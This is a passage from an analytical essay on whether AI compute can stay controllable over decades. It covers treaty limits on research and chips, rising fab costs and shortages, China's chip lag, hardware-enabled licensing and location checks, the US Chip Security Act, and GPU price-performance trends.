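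To avoid having to lower the cap so often, the agreement also restricts research into better training methods, training across scattered sites, more efficient AI chips and advances in manufacturing them. The council could also limit how many AI chips factories make each year, so that no country could stockpile enough for a sudden breakout. If all this worked, both columns of the table would stop changing.

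Enforcing limits on AI research and hardware development would be far harder than regulating a few companies. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough for a government to interview. The main hardware companies employ about a million people, so Scher and colleagues suggest monitoring the firms instead. Some of the processes used to make AI chips are also used to make smartphone chips, so it would be difficult to freeze progress in AI chips without holding back smartphone chips too. A secret project with a few researchers and common hardware might escape notice.

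MIRI has kept to the plan. It published an informal short version, *Summary*, in May 2026, and Barnett's later paper builds on the same agreement. Barnett considers research restrictions necessary for any restraint that lasts more than a few months, and considers continued algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse. Barnett also suggests capping the memory of unmonitored clusters and steering small customers toward cloud services, so that fewer chips are privately held. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes the option of monitoring a large share of compute from the start rather than expanding monitoring later. That would give inspectors more leeway as the amount of compute needed for dangerous AI fell, but it would impose the cost of monitoring on many owners years before their machines could do anything dangerous.

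## The view that slower chip progress would keep computing scarce

The two views above assume that hardware keeps improving. At the recent rate of 49% a year, better hardware alone closes a thousandfold gap in about 17 years. At 10% a year, it would take about 72 years. If chip progress slowed that much, a dangerous amount of compute might stay out of reach of small groups for decades. Few companies would make the best chips and few could afford to buy many of them, so governments could keep track of both the makers and the buyers.

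### Why each generation costs more

For most of the chip industry's history, the number of transistors on a chip doubled every few years (Moore's law) while the cost of making the chip stayed about the same. As Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Semiconductors* (2023) explains, a manufacturer could therefore build last year's device for less, or a more powerful one for the same money.

That saving has disappeared at the leading edge. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*, Milind Shah of Google found that the cost per transistor stopped falling with the 28-nanometre generation, which TSMC put into mass production in 2012. It may now be rising. The industry analyst Bajarin (2026) estimates in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* that a billion transistors on a large AI chip cost about $5.40 to make in TSMC's N5 process and will cost about $11 in A16, three generations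 later. Bajarin based these figures on uncertain data about prices, defects and transistor density, and is more confident that the cost is rising than in the exact amounts.

Factories are a large part of the cost. Bajarin estimates that the equipment and buildings needed to process 50,000 wafers a month cost $16 billion for N5 and $28 billion to $30 billion for the newest generations. (A wafer is the silicon disc on which a factory makes many chips at once.) At the last major transition, manufacturers could reuse 60% to 70% of their equipment, but the newest transistor designs make much of it obsolete. ASML's current EUV machines start at about $220 million each and the next kind costs about $380 million, according to Simon-Kucher's *The end of automatic cost decline*. Simon-Kucher counts a dozen leading-edge manufacturers in 2000, six in 2010 and three in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *Clash of the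 Foundries* warned that rising costs could force out Samsung or Intel, leaving TSMC with one competitor.

Customers pay for this through higher wafer prices. Supply-chain sources cited by TrendForce put the price of a wafer at roughly $30,000 for TSMC's 2-nanometre process and $25,000 to $27,000 for its 3-nanometre process. An A16 wafer is rumoured to cost $45,000. In November 2026, TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) reported that TSMC and other manufacturers had told chip designers to expect increases of 10% to more than 20% in 2027.

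Buyers of AI chips still get more computing power per dollar with each generation, because designers have found other ways to improve the chips. One was to use shorter number formats, but Epoch AI points out that common formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, which leaves little room for more. A slowdown in price-performance is therefore plausible, though it has not happened yet.

### The shortages of 2025 and 2026

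Computing power is already scarce, though mainly because demand has grown faster than supply. An AI chip needs advanced wafers, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and CoWoS packaging, which joins the processor to its memory. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* tracks all three because a shortage of any one can hold up production. Memory was perhaps the tightest in late 2025, when a Micron executive called the gap between demand and supply the worst in 25 years in the industry. By April 2026, according to Bajarin, buyers had claimed nearly all HBM supply into 2028.

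Wafers are also in short supply. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said in October 2026 that demand still far exceeded supply and that he could not tell whether the gap would widen or narrow (郑 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, published by the Chinese business news service Yicai). TSMC has nearly 20 factories under construction and plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on expansion in 2026.

A shortage helps regulators while it lasts. Before allocating capacity, TSMC reportedly now checks a customer's finances and its progress on building data centres, and asks for cash for any part of an order above the customer's credit limit. These terms disadvantage small or secretive buyers and give the supplier a lot of information about the others. But the shortage also funds new factories, which will make chips for years after it ends.

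### The proposal to slow chips on purpose

Governments could also slow chip progress deliberately. The essayist Gwern considered how they might do this in *Slowing Moore's Law*, written mostly around 2012. The essay concerned the emulation of human brains on computers, a risk that gets less attention today. Emulation would probably need far more hardware than AI designed from scratch, so slower chip progress would delay it more. The same method could delay any AI system that depends on cheap computing.

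Gwern's argument starts from the fact that chipmaking is concentrated in a few enormous factories. Making chips in small quantities would be so expensive that producers could not easily escape regulation by spreading production across smaller plants. Chip factories would also be very hard to hide, unlike illegal drug production, which can fit in a bathroom. One chip factory drew 55 to 65 megawatts of electricity, and Intel's Fab 11X has 400,000 square feet of cleanrooms.

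Accidents can easily interrupt production. In December 2010, a voltage drop lasting less than a tenth of a second hit a Toshiba flash-memory factory. The factory took two days to recover, and world flash-memory output for the quarter fell by an estimated 7.5%. The 2011 floods in Thailand hit the area where a quarter of the world's hard drives were made. Gwern estimated that the floods set hard-drive prices back by two years, and prices did not then return to their old trend. The cost per gigabyte at Backblaze, a storage company, fell 45% between January 2009 and January 2011, but only 26% between January 2015 and January 2017. The floods may not fully explain this slowdown, since the industry was also merging into three manufacturers.

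Gwern compares chip factories with nuclear weapons, which spread to far fewer countries than many people expected. The countries that did get them mostly built crude designs, which suggests that the most advanced form of a technology is the easiest to suppress. But the United States did not attack the Soviet Union even to keep it from getting the bomb, and Gwern thinks no country would bomb chip factories to delay AI, where the case for an attack is weaker.

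The remaining option is an international agreement. Gwern thought China was very unlikely to join one because its government depended on economic growth, distrusted international agreements and felt entitled to develop as the West had. Anthony Berglas had proposed banning the production of faster computers but later decided that restricting hardware could not work.

Tech Policy Press' *Putting Speed Limits on Silicon Chips* proposes a limit on how densely manufacturers may pack transistors, partly because of energy use. Its author expects the limit to reduce costs and open the market to new companies. Both would be good for competition policy, but they would weaken a compute control that relies on a few suppliers.

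### How a slowdown helps followers

If two countries' chipmakers improve at the same rate and one is five years behind, the follower's disadvantage equals the leader's progress over those five years. With yearly growth g and a lag of L years, the leader gets (1 + g)ᴸ times as much computing power per dollar.

| Yearly growth in price-performance | Leader's advantage, follower 5 years behind | Leader's advantage, follower 10 years behind |
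|---|---|---|
| 49% | 7× | 54× |
| 32% (doubling every 2.5 years) | 4× | 16× |
| 10% | 1.6× | 2.6× |
| 0% | None | None |

A government can make up for a 1.6-fold disadvantage by spending 60% more. Making up for a sevenfold disadvantage is much harder, and almost no one could make up for a 54-fold one. Export controls on chips have little effect unless the disadvantage grows in this way. In 2024, CNAS projected that a developer limited to older, exportable chips might pay ten times as much for training by 2027. That projected gap came from improvements in everyone else's chips, so it would stop growing if those chips stopped improving.

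The lag would probably shrink too, because a follower can copy methods that already work, while the leader has to find new ones. High prices also encourage customers to look for other suppliers. According to 金融界's *再涨价！消息称台积电先进晶圆价格2027Q1拟计划再上调6%~8%* (2026), some of TSMC's customers have begun looking, and Samsung is trying to win their orders by making more than 70% of the chips in its improved 2-nanometre process usable. Elon Musk's companies have started their own chipmaking project, Terafab, though TSMC insists on operating any factory it shares with them.

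Prices could then fall without technical progress. Bajarin reports that sellers of AI GPUs keep gross margins of around 75%, so a chip that costs $10,000 to make sells for about $40,000. If competition pushed the margin down to 30%, the same chip would sell for about $14,300, and a dollar would buy 2.8 times as much computing power. At the long-run rate of improvement, engineers need nearly four years to achieve the same gain. TSMC's gross margin was 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026, so competition among manufacturers could reduce prices further. Simon-Kucher expects chip suppliers to become more interchangeable when none has a clear lead in manufacturing, partly because designers now combine several smaller chips in one package.

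These savings have a limit, since no manufacturer can sell below cost forever. Gwern expected that if research ended, producers could make existing processes somewhat more efficient but would soon run out of savings. A slowdown might therefore lead to several more years of falling prices and then a plateau, rather than the thousandfold drop that continued progress would bring. Slower progress also might not bring competition. The hard-drive industry became more concentrated as progress slowed, and Gwern suspected that the three remaining manufacturers had less reason to undercut one another.

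### China as the live test

China's chipmakers, which the United States and its allies are trying to hold back, remain far behind in late 2026. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million AI chips this year, while Nvidia will make about 6 million. Huawei's main chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, is about a seventh as fast as Nvidia's B300 and half as fast as Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Huawei will therefore produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay around four years behind through 2030.

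Manufacturing is the main reason. Huawei depends on SMIC, a Chinese company that cannot buy EUV machines and packs transistors less densely than TSMC. SMIC also has little capacity in its 7-nanometre-class process, which is comparable to a generation TSMC moved past long ago. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, consider this shortage a more immediate constraint than chip design. Somala and Bye think China probably won't produce its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

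Other parts of the industry are catching up faster. Hsiao (2026), in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one*, reports that Chinese factories making older chips now run at full capacity and earn money. According to Futurum's *Escape Velocity*, China is only one generation behind in high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease as Chinese production grows through 2030, after which the weakness of Huawei's chips will hold the country back more. Yu (2026), in *China's advanced-chip gap could close well before its lithography gap does*, is also more optimistic about the chips.

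Huawei also hopes to get around its lack of EUV by stacking layers of transistors, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Its AI chips will not use the technique until 2030, while Nvidia reportedly plans to stack its own, denser chips in 2028. In an interview covered by China Daily's *Western chip giants could hit their limits* (2026), Huawei's chief chip scientist, Liao Heng, said that companies such as Nvidia were approaching a physical limit. Liao has an obvious interest in that being true, but he is right that such a limit would help Huawei.

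Huawei plans to make its chips seven times as fast over two generations. If it succeeded and Nvidia never improved on the B300, the two companies' chips would be about equally fast by around 2030, though Huawei would still make fewer of them. The real improvement might be smaller, because part of the planned gain comes from using shorter numbers, but most of the present gap in speed would still close in a few years if Nvidia made no further progress. The forecast of a lasting four-year lag therefore assumes that Nvidia keeps improving its chips.

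The controls may also make the country that is behind try harder to catch up. Under the export rules of January 2026, Chinese companies could buy just under a million of Nvidia's H200 chips, more than twice the number of comparable chips that analysts expected Chinese factories to make that year. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, Tang and Tran (2026) found that even this offer did not appear to be weakening China's drive to supply itself. They warn that each new condition on access could shorten how long Chinese companies depend on American ones.

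Four years is long enough to matter if transformative AI arrives by 2030. But over three decades, China could be ten years late with its own EUV machines and still have most of the period left to use them.

### Which slowdowns would help

If physical limits on energy use or transistor size stopped everyone's chips from improving, controls aimed at small groups would last longer, because a private buyer who couldn't afford enough computing power in the first year might still be unable to in the thirtieth. But controls meant to keep one country behind another would weaken, because the follower would eventually reach the same limits and could then build more factories. Owners would also have less reason to replace old chips, so the number in use could keep growing even if yearly production didn't grow.

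A slowdown in chip progress caused by rising factory costs would do more to keep chipmaking concentrated, provided that each new generation was still better and only a few companies could afford to make it. Rupp and Selberherr modelled this kind of slowdown in a 2011 paper that Gwern cites. In their model, once the cost of a factory reaches a fixed share of world output, that cost can grow only as fast as the world economy, and chips improve more slowly. With the share set at 0.03%, the slowdown begins around 2025. That share of today's world economy is about $35 billion, only slightly more than Bajarin's estimate for a large new factory.

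However, such a slowdown could easily turn into a halt. Bajarin thinks that AI now pays for leading-edge chipmaking, and that without it rising costs would have limited progress much more severely. If AI companies earned less than investors expect, manufacturers might cancel the next generation of factories. The leading manufacturers would then stop advancing, and followers could catch up just as they would if chips reached a physical limit.

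The effect of a deliberate slowdown depends on who has to obey it. Today's controls on chipmaking equipment slow only China, which falls further behind as other producers improve. A limit on American and Taiwanese factories that China did not accept would narrow that gap. A limit on every producer could help a long pause in AI development, because better chips would no longer raise the lower bound of controllability. But China would have to agree, as would any other country that later learned to make advanced chips. Better algorithms would also still let people do more with the chips they already had.

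## The view that long timelines leave time to build controls into chips

If timelines are long, governments could also use the time to build controls into the chips themselves. Export rules mostly apply at the point of sale, and afterwards regulators depend on inspectors, customs officers and the buyer's honesty. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature of a chip or server that reports, verifies or limits how people use it. Because it is built into the hardware, it could keep working as long as the chip does.

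Such features would weaken the argument from cheap hardware. The lower bound of controllability rises because no agency can keep track of millions of small machines. If each machine needed a valid licence to run, the agency would not have to find them all, and common hardware might stay controllable. But engineers need years to develop these features, and factories need several more to make enough chips with them. Institutions also take time to build. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the nuclear non-proliferation regime took decades, and cites Haydn Belfield's view that similar bodies for AI might take years or decades. Very little of this will exist if transformative AI arrives in 2027 or 2028, but there is a reasonable chance of finishing the work in time if it arrives in the 2040s.

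### What the features would do

Location reporting is the closest to general use. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with its secret key, and the server times the round trip. Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond and nothing travels faster, so a reply that arrives within two milliseconds comes from at most 300 kilometres away. A chip in Beijing would need at least about 30 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, about 4,500 kilometres away. Its owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but making it seem nearer would require extracting the key and answering from a machine closer to the server.

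Brass and Aarne estimated that a network of several dozen servers for this kind of check would cost less than $1 million over several years, in an analysis cited by *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but it does not show who is using the chip, so a Chinese company that rented computing power in Malaysia would pass the check.

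In attestation, a chip produces a signed statement about itself or its work. Nvidia's H100 already has a secret key fused in at the factory, a start-up check for unsigned firmware, and a protected mode that hides code and data even from the machine's owner. A developer might one day use such features to prove that a training run stayed under a legal limit without revealing the model. But in April 2026 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported that the protected mode did not yet support work spread over several GPUs, and frontier training runs use thousands. The H100 also has counters that record its operations, but Nvidia designed them for debugging and owners can reach them through the firmware, so they would be poor evidence against an owner determined to cheat.

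A renewable licence would let a regulator stop a chip as well as monitor it. In a design by James Petrie, thousands of small circuits spread across the chip each hold an allowance that shrinks as the chip computes. When the allowance runs out, the circuit blocks the logic it controls until it receives a new, correctly signed licence. Each circuit needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would use 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100. RAND, an American research organisation, has described a milder version that would slow an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal speed. Part of the technique is familiar, since Intel already sells processors with features that it can switch on after purchase. Nobody has yet manufactured Petrie's circuits and tested them against physical attack.

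Limits on the links between chips are the least developed of the four. One proposal would let a chip exchange data quickly with chips in its authorised group, but at less than one gigabyte per second with any chip outside it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates on-chip versions of this as speculative, and warns that developers are learning to train models over slow connections. Start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet links.

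Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, would combine several of these functions. A second processor, sealed in a protective case with the AI chip, would check everything that goes in or out and could erase its secrets if someone opened the case. Authorised parties could change its rules through firmware updates. These updates would be valuable over decades because regulators would have to keep lowering any limit on training as algorithms improved.

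The same taxonomy rates 20 mechanisms, some of which need no new hardware, from deployable now to speculative. Cloud billing records and physical inspections are deployable now, and software location checks are close to it. Metering, proof of what a chip has been used to train, and off-switches still need research, though a treaty between rivals would rely on them most.

### How long the work would take

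The most widely cited estimates of how long this would take come from a report that CNAS published in January 2024. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites its estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that the chips would then need four more years to spread widely enough. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a forecasting essay from early 2026, cites a longer estimate from the same report, four to eight years, for protection that could withstand a state that physically has the chip.

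| Stage | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Simple checks through a firmware update | Months | *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* |
| Research and development by chip companies | 18 months to 4 years | CNAS |
| The same, with protection against state attackers | 4 to 8 years | CNAS |
| Law, from first bill to first requirement | About 2.5 years | The US Chip Security Act, if it passes in December 2026 |
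| Wait for a new chip design | 1 to 2 years | Nvidia's usual interval between designs |
| Replacement of chips in major data centres | 3 to 5 years | *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* |

Some stages can overlap. Congress can debate a bill while engineers build prototypes, and security testing has to continue after the chips go on sale. The essay takes a year off the development time to account for progress since 2024 and concludes that strongly protected chips could be common in major data centres between about 2032 and 2037. It adds another year if companies wait for a law before starting. A quicker plan would add protective parts to existing servers and send inspectors to look for signs of tampering. That plan might take until 2029 to 2033.

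These estimates assume plenty of money and willing chipmakers, and neither is available at present. FlexHEG projects received about $4 million in late 2024 and demonstrated an early prototype, but by early 2026 no project was active. The essay gave even odds that hardware with strong protection against tampering would be on sale before 2030, but only about 15% if commercial demand had to fund it without government help.

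A long wait helps only if someone uses it to build the controls, and the incentive to start is weak while the danger seems distant. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks, another obstacle is that trade associations want proof that the technology works at global scale before any law requires it, but companies are unlikely to deploy it at that scale without a law.

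### What Congress and Nvidia have done so far

Eight members of the House introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The bill would require exporters to verify where advanced AI chips are. One of its sponsors, the former physicist Bill Foster, had told Reuters about a stronger plan to prevent chips from starting up without a proper licence, but the bill left that out. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the draft banned features that could disable a chip without due process and postponed more intrusive measures until after a feasibility study.

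The industry resisted even the weaker version. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Yet Nvidia's representatives had privately told Foster that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing and Nvidia did not comment, but software that Nvidia already offers makes the account believable.

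*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the original bill with the text that a House committee passed in March 2026, which has longer deadlines. Exported chips would need a first security mechanism within one year of enactment, instead of 180 days. The Commerce Department would have two years to study stronger mechanisms and two more to require them, and it could decide not to. Rehman, who has no legal training, complains that some of these periods are longer than the time left before dangerous AI. Four years is tolerable for someone who expects dangerous AI to be decades away. If the law took effect in December 2026 and the department used all its time, the stronger requirement would begin at the end of 2030. CNAS estimates that deployment would take four years, so the chips would be widespread around the end of 2034.

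The committee's text also lets the department choose the method. Periodic audits at the buyer's site would be enough, but Rehman notes that an owner who expects an audit can move illicit chips beforehand. Another clause would allow but not require the department to keep a register of the location and user of every advanced chip exported. The register could later help verify a treaty.

The bill has a good chance of becoming law. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) reported that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding a group of chip bills to the annual defence bill on 3 December 2026. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes his endorsement as the last approval that congressional leaders needed for three bills. The other two would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China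 for at least 18 months and tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for over half a century.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software lets customers confirm the identity and location of their GPUs for government audits. On 30 November 2026, the company said it would make the software compulsory for neoclouds (firms that rent out AI chips) outside the United States, according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. It gave no start date. The software's signed reports work only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, according to Voltgrid News.

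Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs. If all of them were B300s, which are about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 on 8-bit numbers, they would equal about 250,000 H100s. That is about 2% of the 15 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted as bought worldwide.

### Replacing the chips already in use

Suppose that every new chip has the required features from a certain date, that total compute then grows by a factor of g each year, and that nobody retires an old chip. After t years, the old chips provide 1/gᵗ of total compute. At the 2.6-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI reported, the old chips provide 38% after one year and the new chips provide 62%.

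| Yearly growth in total compute | New chips' share after 1 year | Years until they hold half | Years until they hold 90% | Years until they hold 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160% (2.6-fold) | 62% | 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| 50% | 33% | 1.7 | 5.7 | 11 |
| 20% | 17% | 3.8 | 12.6 | 25 |
| 5% | 5% | 14 | 47 | 94 |

The present boom would therefore be a good time to require controls in new chips. With compute growing 160% a year, chips with controls would make up 90% of the world's compute within three years. That growth rate cannot last for decades. If it fell to 20% before the requirement was introduced, reaching the same share would take more than twelve years, unless owners retired many old chips. A treaty that limited chip production, as MIRI proposes, would slow the replacement further.

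But during a boom, waiting for the features to be ready leaves many more chips in the world without them. The stock of these chips multiplies by 2.6 every year, so 15 million H100-equivalents would become 39 million after one year and about 685 million after four. With 20% annual growth, the stock would reach only 31 million after four years. Fast growth does make the older chips a small share of the total sooner once new chips must have the features.

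Even if new chips reached 99% of the total, the original 15 million H100-equivalents would still work. Performing 10²⁶ operations in 100 days takes about 12,000 H100s at full speed, so one old chip in a thousand would be enough. The old chips also become more useful as algorithms improve. If efficiency tripled each year, then after five years about 50 of the old H100s could match the result of that run.

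How much old chips without built-in controls matter depends on what the control is for. A government that wants to supervise the leading developers can mostly ignore them, because they soon become too small a share of the total to support a frontier project. For a control on a fixed dangerous capability, the number of old chips that remain matters more than their share, because a group that needs 50 unlicensed chips can still use them when the world has a billion licensed ones.

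*Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* describes several options for older hardware. A firmware update is the simplest, but it gives weak security and works only if the chip already has suitable features. Adding parts to servers in large data centres might take two to four years, and attackers can defeat these more easily than parts inside the chip. Governments could also order owners to scrap all older chips. Replacing 15 million H100-equivalents would cost about $510 billion at the H100's launch price, although newer chips would supply the same compute for less. Banning further production of chips without control features would cost far less. The cheapest option is to ban only the development of new designs without these features and wait for the old designs to become uncompetitive, but this would be very slow on its own.

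The Chip Security Act would cover new chips only if they are exported or transferred abroad, and most of the world's AI supercomputers are in the United States. Nvidia might put the same security features in every chip to avoid the cost of separate designs, but the bill would not require owners in the United States to turn them on.

### Whether governments will still have the leverage

A requirement to build controls into chips works today because a few companies in allied countries make nearly all the best chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that this advantage will last until about 2032 in a pessimistic case and 2036 in an optimistic one. Its author worries about both new Chinese factories and better methods of training across scattered machines. Under the four-year deadline in the Chip Security Act, the controls would be widely deployed at the end of 2034, between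 those two dates.

Those dates are judgments, and China's chipmakers may need longer to catch up. But even a long delay would help the long-wait view less than it might seem to, because governments need leverage both when the requirement begins and each time a chip company designs a new generation. If a capable supplier outside the agreement appeared in 2040, buyers could get unlicensed chips from then on, however well the controls on earlier chips had worked. A thirty-year wait therefore gives engineers more time, but it also requires the chipmaking countries to keep cooperating throughout.

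Countries could join the agreement before they become able to make the best chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* suggests starting with national rules, then agreements between pairs of countries, then a wider treaty, which is roughly the order in which nuclear controls developed. If China took part and required the same features in its own chips, the spread of chipmaking would weaken the controls less. Both sides would have to trust the design, which is one reason Petrie and colleagues recommend open-source security parts that anyone can examine.

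### Decades of attacks and elections

Security features rarely stay secure for decades. Intel's SGX, which creates a protected area inside a processor, suffered several successful attacks, including Foreshadow, Plundervolt and SGAxe. New firmware can fix some flaws, but designers cannot easily change anything permanent in the silicon, which in Petrie's design includes the keys used to check licences. If a future quantum computer broke the signature method, or someone stole the matching private key, an attacker could issue licences to every chip of that design.

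The likely method of attack depends on the attacker's resources. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* expects ordinary companies to look for flaws in software, and well-funded private groups to try disturbing a chip's voltage or measuring its power use to learn its secrets. States can cut open a chip and edit its circuits, but they would struggle to do this to thousands of chips. The greater danger is that a state plants a weakness at the factory, which would appear in a whole production run.

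The taxonomy therefore recommends chips that show evidence of tampering, with inspectors to look for it, instead of chips that nobody can ever break. This seems achievable in a few hundred large data centres, but it does much less for chips that have left them, since inspectors cannot examine a machine they do not know about. A flaw that takes fifteen years to find is still useful to whoever owns the chips by then, so older chips become the weak part of the system even if they were secure when new.

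Politics can undo a control faster than attackers can. President Biden's order on AI lasted less than fifteen months. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, lobbied Congress to remove a chip measure from the defence bill, and a year later congressional leaders agreed to include three chip measures. A requirement that began in 2030 would go through seven American presidential elections by the end of 2056. A later government could let the licences become a formality, or disable chips used by foreign rivals and domestic critics.

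One advantage of physical features is that, once a company has designed them into its chips, a new government can revive a dormant rule with a firmware update instead of waiting years for new hardware. But this only works if someone has maintained the keys and servers in the meantime.

### Buyers who go elsewhere

Few governments would want another country to be able to switch off their computers. Petrie and colleagues concede that fully automatic enforcement on the chip is unlikely to be feasible, partly because countries would see it as a violation of their sovereignty. They suggest requiring approval for important operations from all, or a majority, of a chosen group of governments. Nobody has designed such a system in detail, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates shared control of training runs as speculative.

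Milder features meet less resistance, at least while the alternative is to go without Nvidia's chips. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, a reseller with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that the new American rules had added delays for honest customers. But the company would gladly promise to use Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approval to buy. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report that cloud providers in the region must join Nvidia's monitoring programme to become official partners.

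Whether buyers accept a monitored chip depends on how much better it is than the alternative. A buyer will accept a location check to get a chip that is seven times as fast, but might not to get one that is 20% faster. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict export controls speed up a rival's own innovation and very loose ones invite evasion. Reporting features are therefore more likely than off-switches to last through real competition, although off-switches would do more to stop a dangerous training run.

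The draft that CSIS analysed excludes consumer hardware. This is sensible in 2026, when a gaming card is a minor concern and tracking millions of them would be intrusive. Over twenty years, however, consumer hardware may match the clusters that governments now want to watch. To control it, lawmakers would have to require licences in ordinary computers before those computers became dangerous. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a warning that limits strict enough to stop small harmful models would disrupt many legitimate academic and business uses.

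## How fast the cost of computation is falling

All four views depend on how quickly hardware gets cheaper. If price-performance doubled every 2.5 years, the cost of a given amount of computing power would fall by a factor of about 4,000 over three decades. With 49% annual growth in price-performance, it would fall by a factor of more than 150,000. The two rates come from studies with very different methods.

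### What the studies measured

Epoch AI merged two datasets into a list of 470 GPUs released by AMD, Intel and Nvidia from 2006 to 2021. It divided each GPU's peak speed on 32-bit numbers by its price and fitted an exponential trend, which showed this ratio doubling every 2.46 years. Among the 26 GPUs on the list that machine-learning researchers commonly used, the ratio doubled every 2.07 years. Epoch AI suspected that this faster rate partly reflected laboratories choosing better GPUs over time, and settled on 2.5 years as the doubling time for the hardware itself.

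In a newer study, from August 2026, Epoch AI measured how much performance buyers got per dollar. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, it added up the total processing performance (TPP) of the AI chips sold, across 24 models, and divided it by what buyers spent on them, in 2025 dollars. Chips that sold in larger numbers therefore counted for more. Performance per dollar grew by 49% a year.

| What Epoch AI measured | Period | Years to double (interval) | Years to a thousandfold gain |
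|---|---|---|---|
| All 470 GPUs | 2006–2021 | 2.46 (2.24–2.72) | 25 |
| GPUs common in machine learning | 2006–2021 | 2.07 (1.54–3.13) | 21 |
| Best-value GPU of each month | 2006–2021 | 2.95 (2.54–3.52) | 29 |
| AI chips sold, weighted by spending | 2023–2025 | 1.7 (1.4–2.3) | 17 |

The first three rows show 95% intervals, and the last row shows a 90% interval, equivalent to growth of 36% to 66% a year.

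The 49% figure depends heavily on one change of chip generation. Price-performance grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, when most of the money was spent on the H100 and closely related chips. It then roughly doubled each year as spending shifted to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives growth of about 40% a year. At that rate, a thousandfold gain would take nearly 21 years.

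The slower rate has a longer record behind it. Epoch AI cites an estimate by the research group AI Impacts that the price-performance of ordinary processors has doubled every 2.3 years since 1940. But the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated that the pace slowed to a doubling every three or four years between about 2008 and 2018. A forecast for the next thirty years should probably start from a doubling time closer to 2.5 years than to 1.7, and allow for slow decades.

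### Why the figures differ

The choice of number format alone can change the estimated doubling time by more than a factor of two. A 2019 study that Epoch AI reviewed found a doubling time of 4.4 years for 32-bit arithmetic, 3.0 years for 16-bit arithmetic, and 1.8 years for 16-bit arithmetic that combines a multiplication and an addition in one step. Epoch AI puts little trust in the last figure because it came from nine data points. Our World in Data's public chart, *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), also uses 32-bit speeds, although developers usually train AI on shorter numbers. A 32-bit figure leaves out much of the improvement that chip designers have made for AI. TPP includes that improvement because it uses the format in which a chip scores best.

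This may explain most of the apparent acceleration from 2.5 years to 1.7. Nvidia's GB300, which began selling in 2025, has about 200 times the TPP of the P100, the company's flagship AI chip of 2016. It costs 5.5 times as much after adjusting for inflation, so Epoch AI calculates that it gives 37 times as much performance per dollar. That is a doubling about every 1.7 years over nine years. Comparing two chips isn't enough to establish a trend, but it suggests that progress measured by TPP was already fast before 2023.

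Prices are another source of disagreement, because list prices differ from what buyers pay. The H100 sold for about $34,000 at its release, but Epoch AI's newer study uses estimates of what buyers paid: $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. The study uses one fixed price for each of the other chips, so it misses later discounts and any premium buyers paid during a shortage.

Supplier margins also affect the comparison. Google and Amazon have mostly kept their chips for their own data centres, so Epoch AI values them at what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners. On that basis, Google's TPU v6e gives 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as an H100, compared with 2.3 times for the GB300. Much of that lead might disappear if Google charged outside buyers as much as Nvidia does. On this measure, average performance per dollar would also rise if the industry bought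 more Google chips and fewer Nvidia ones, even if neither company's chips improved.

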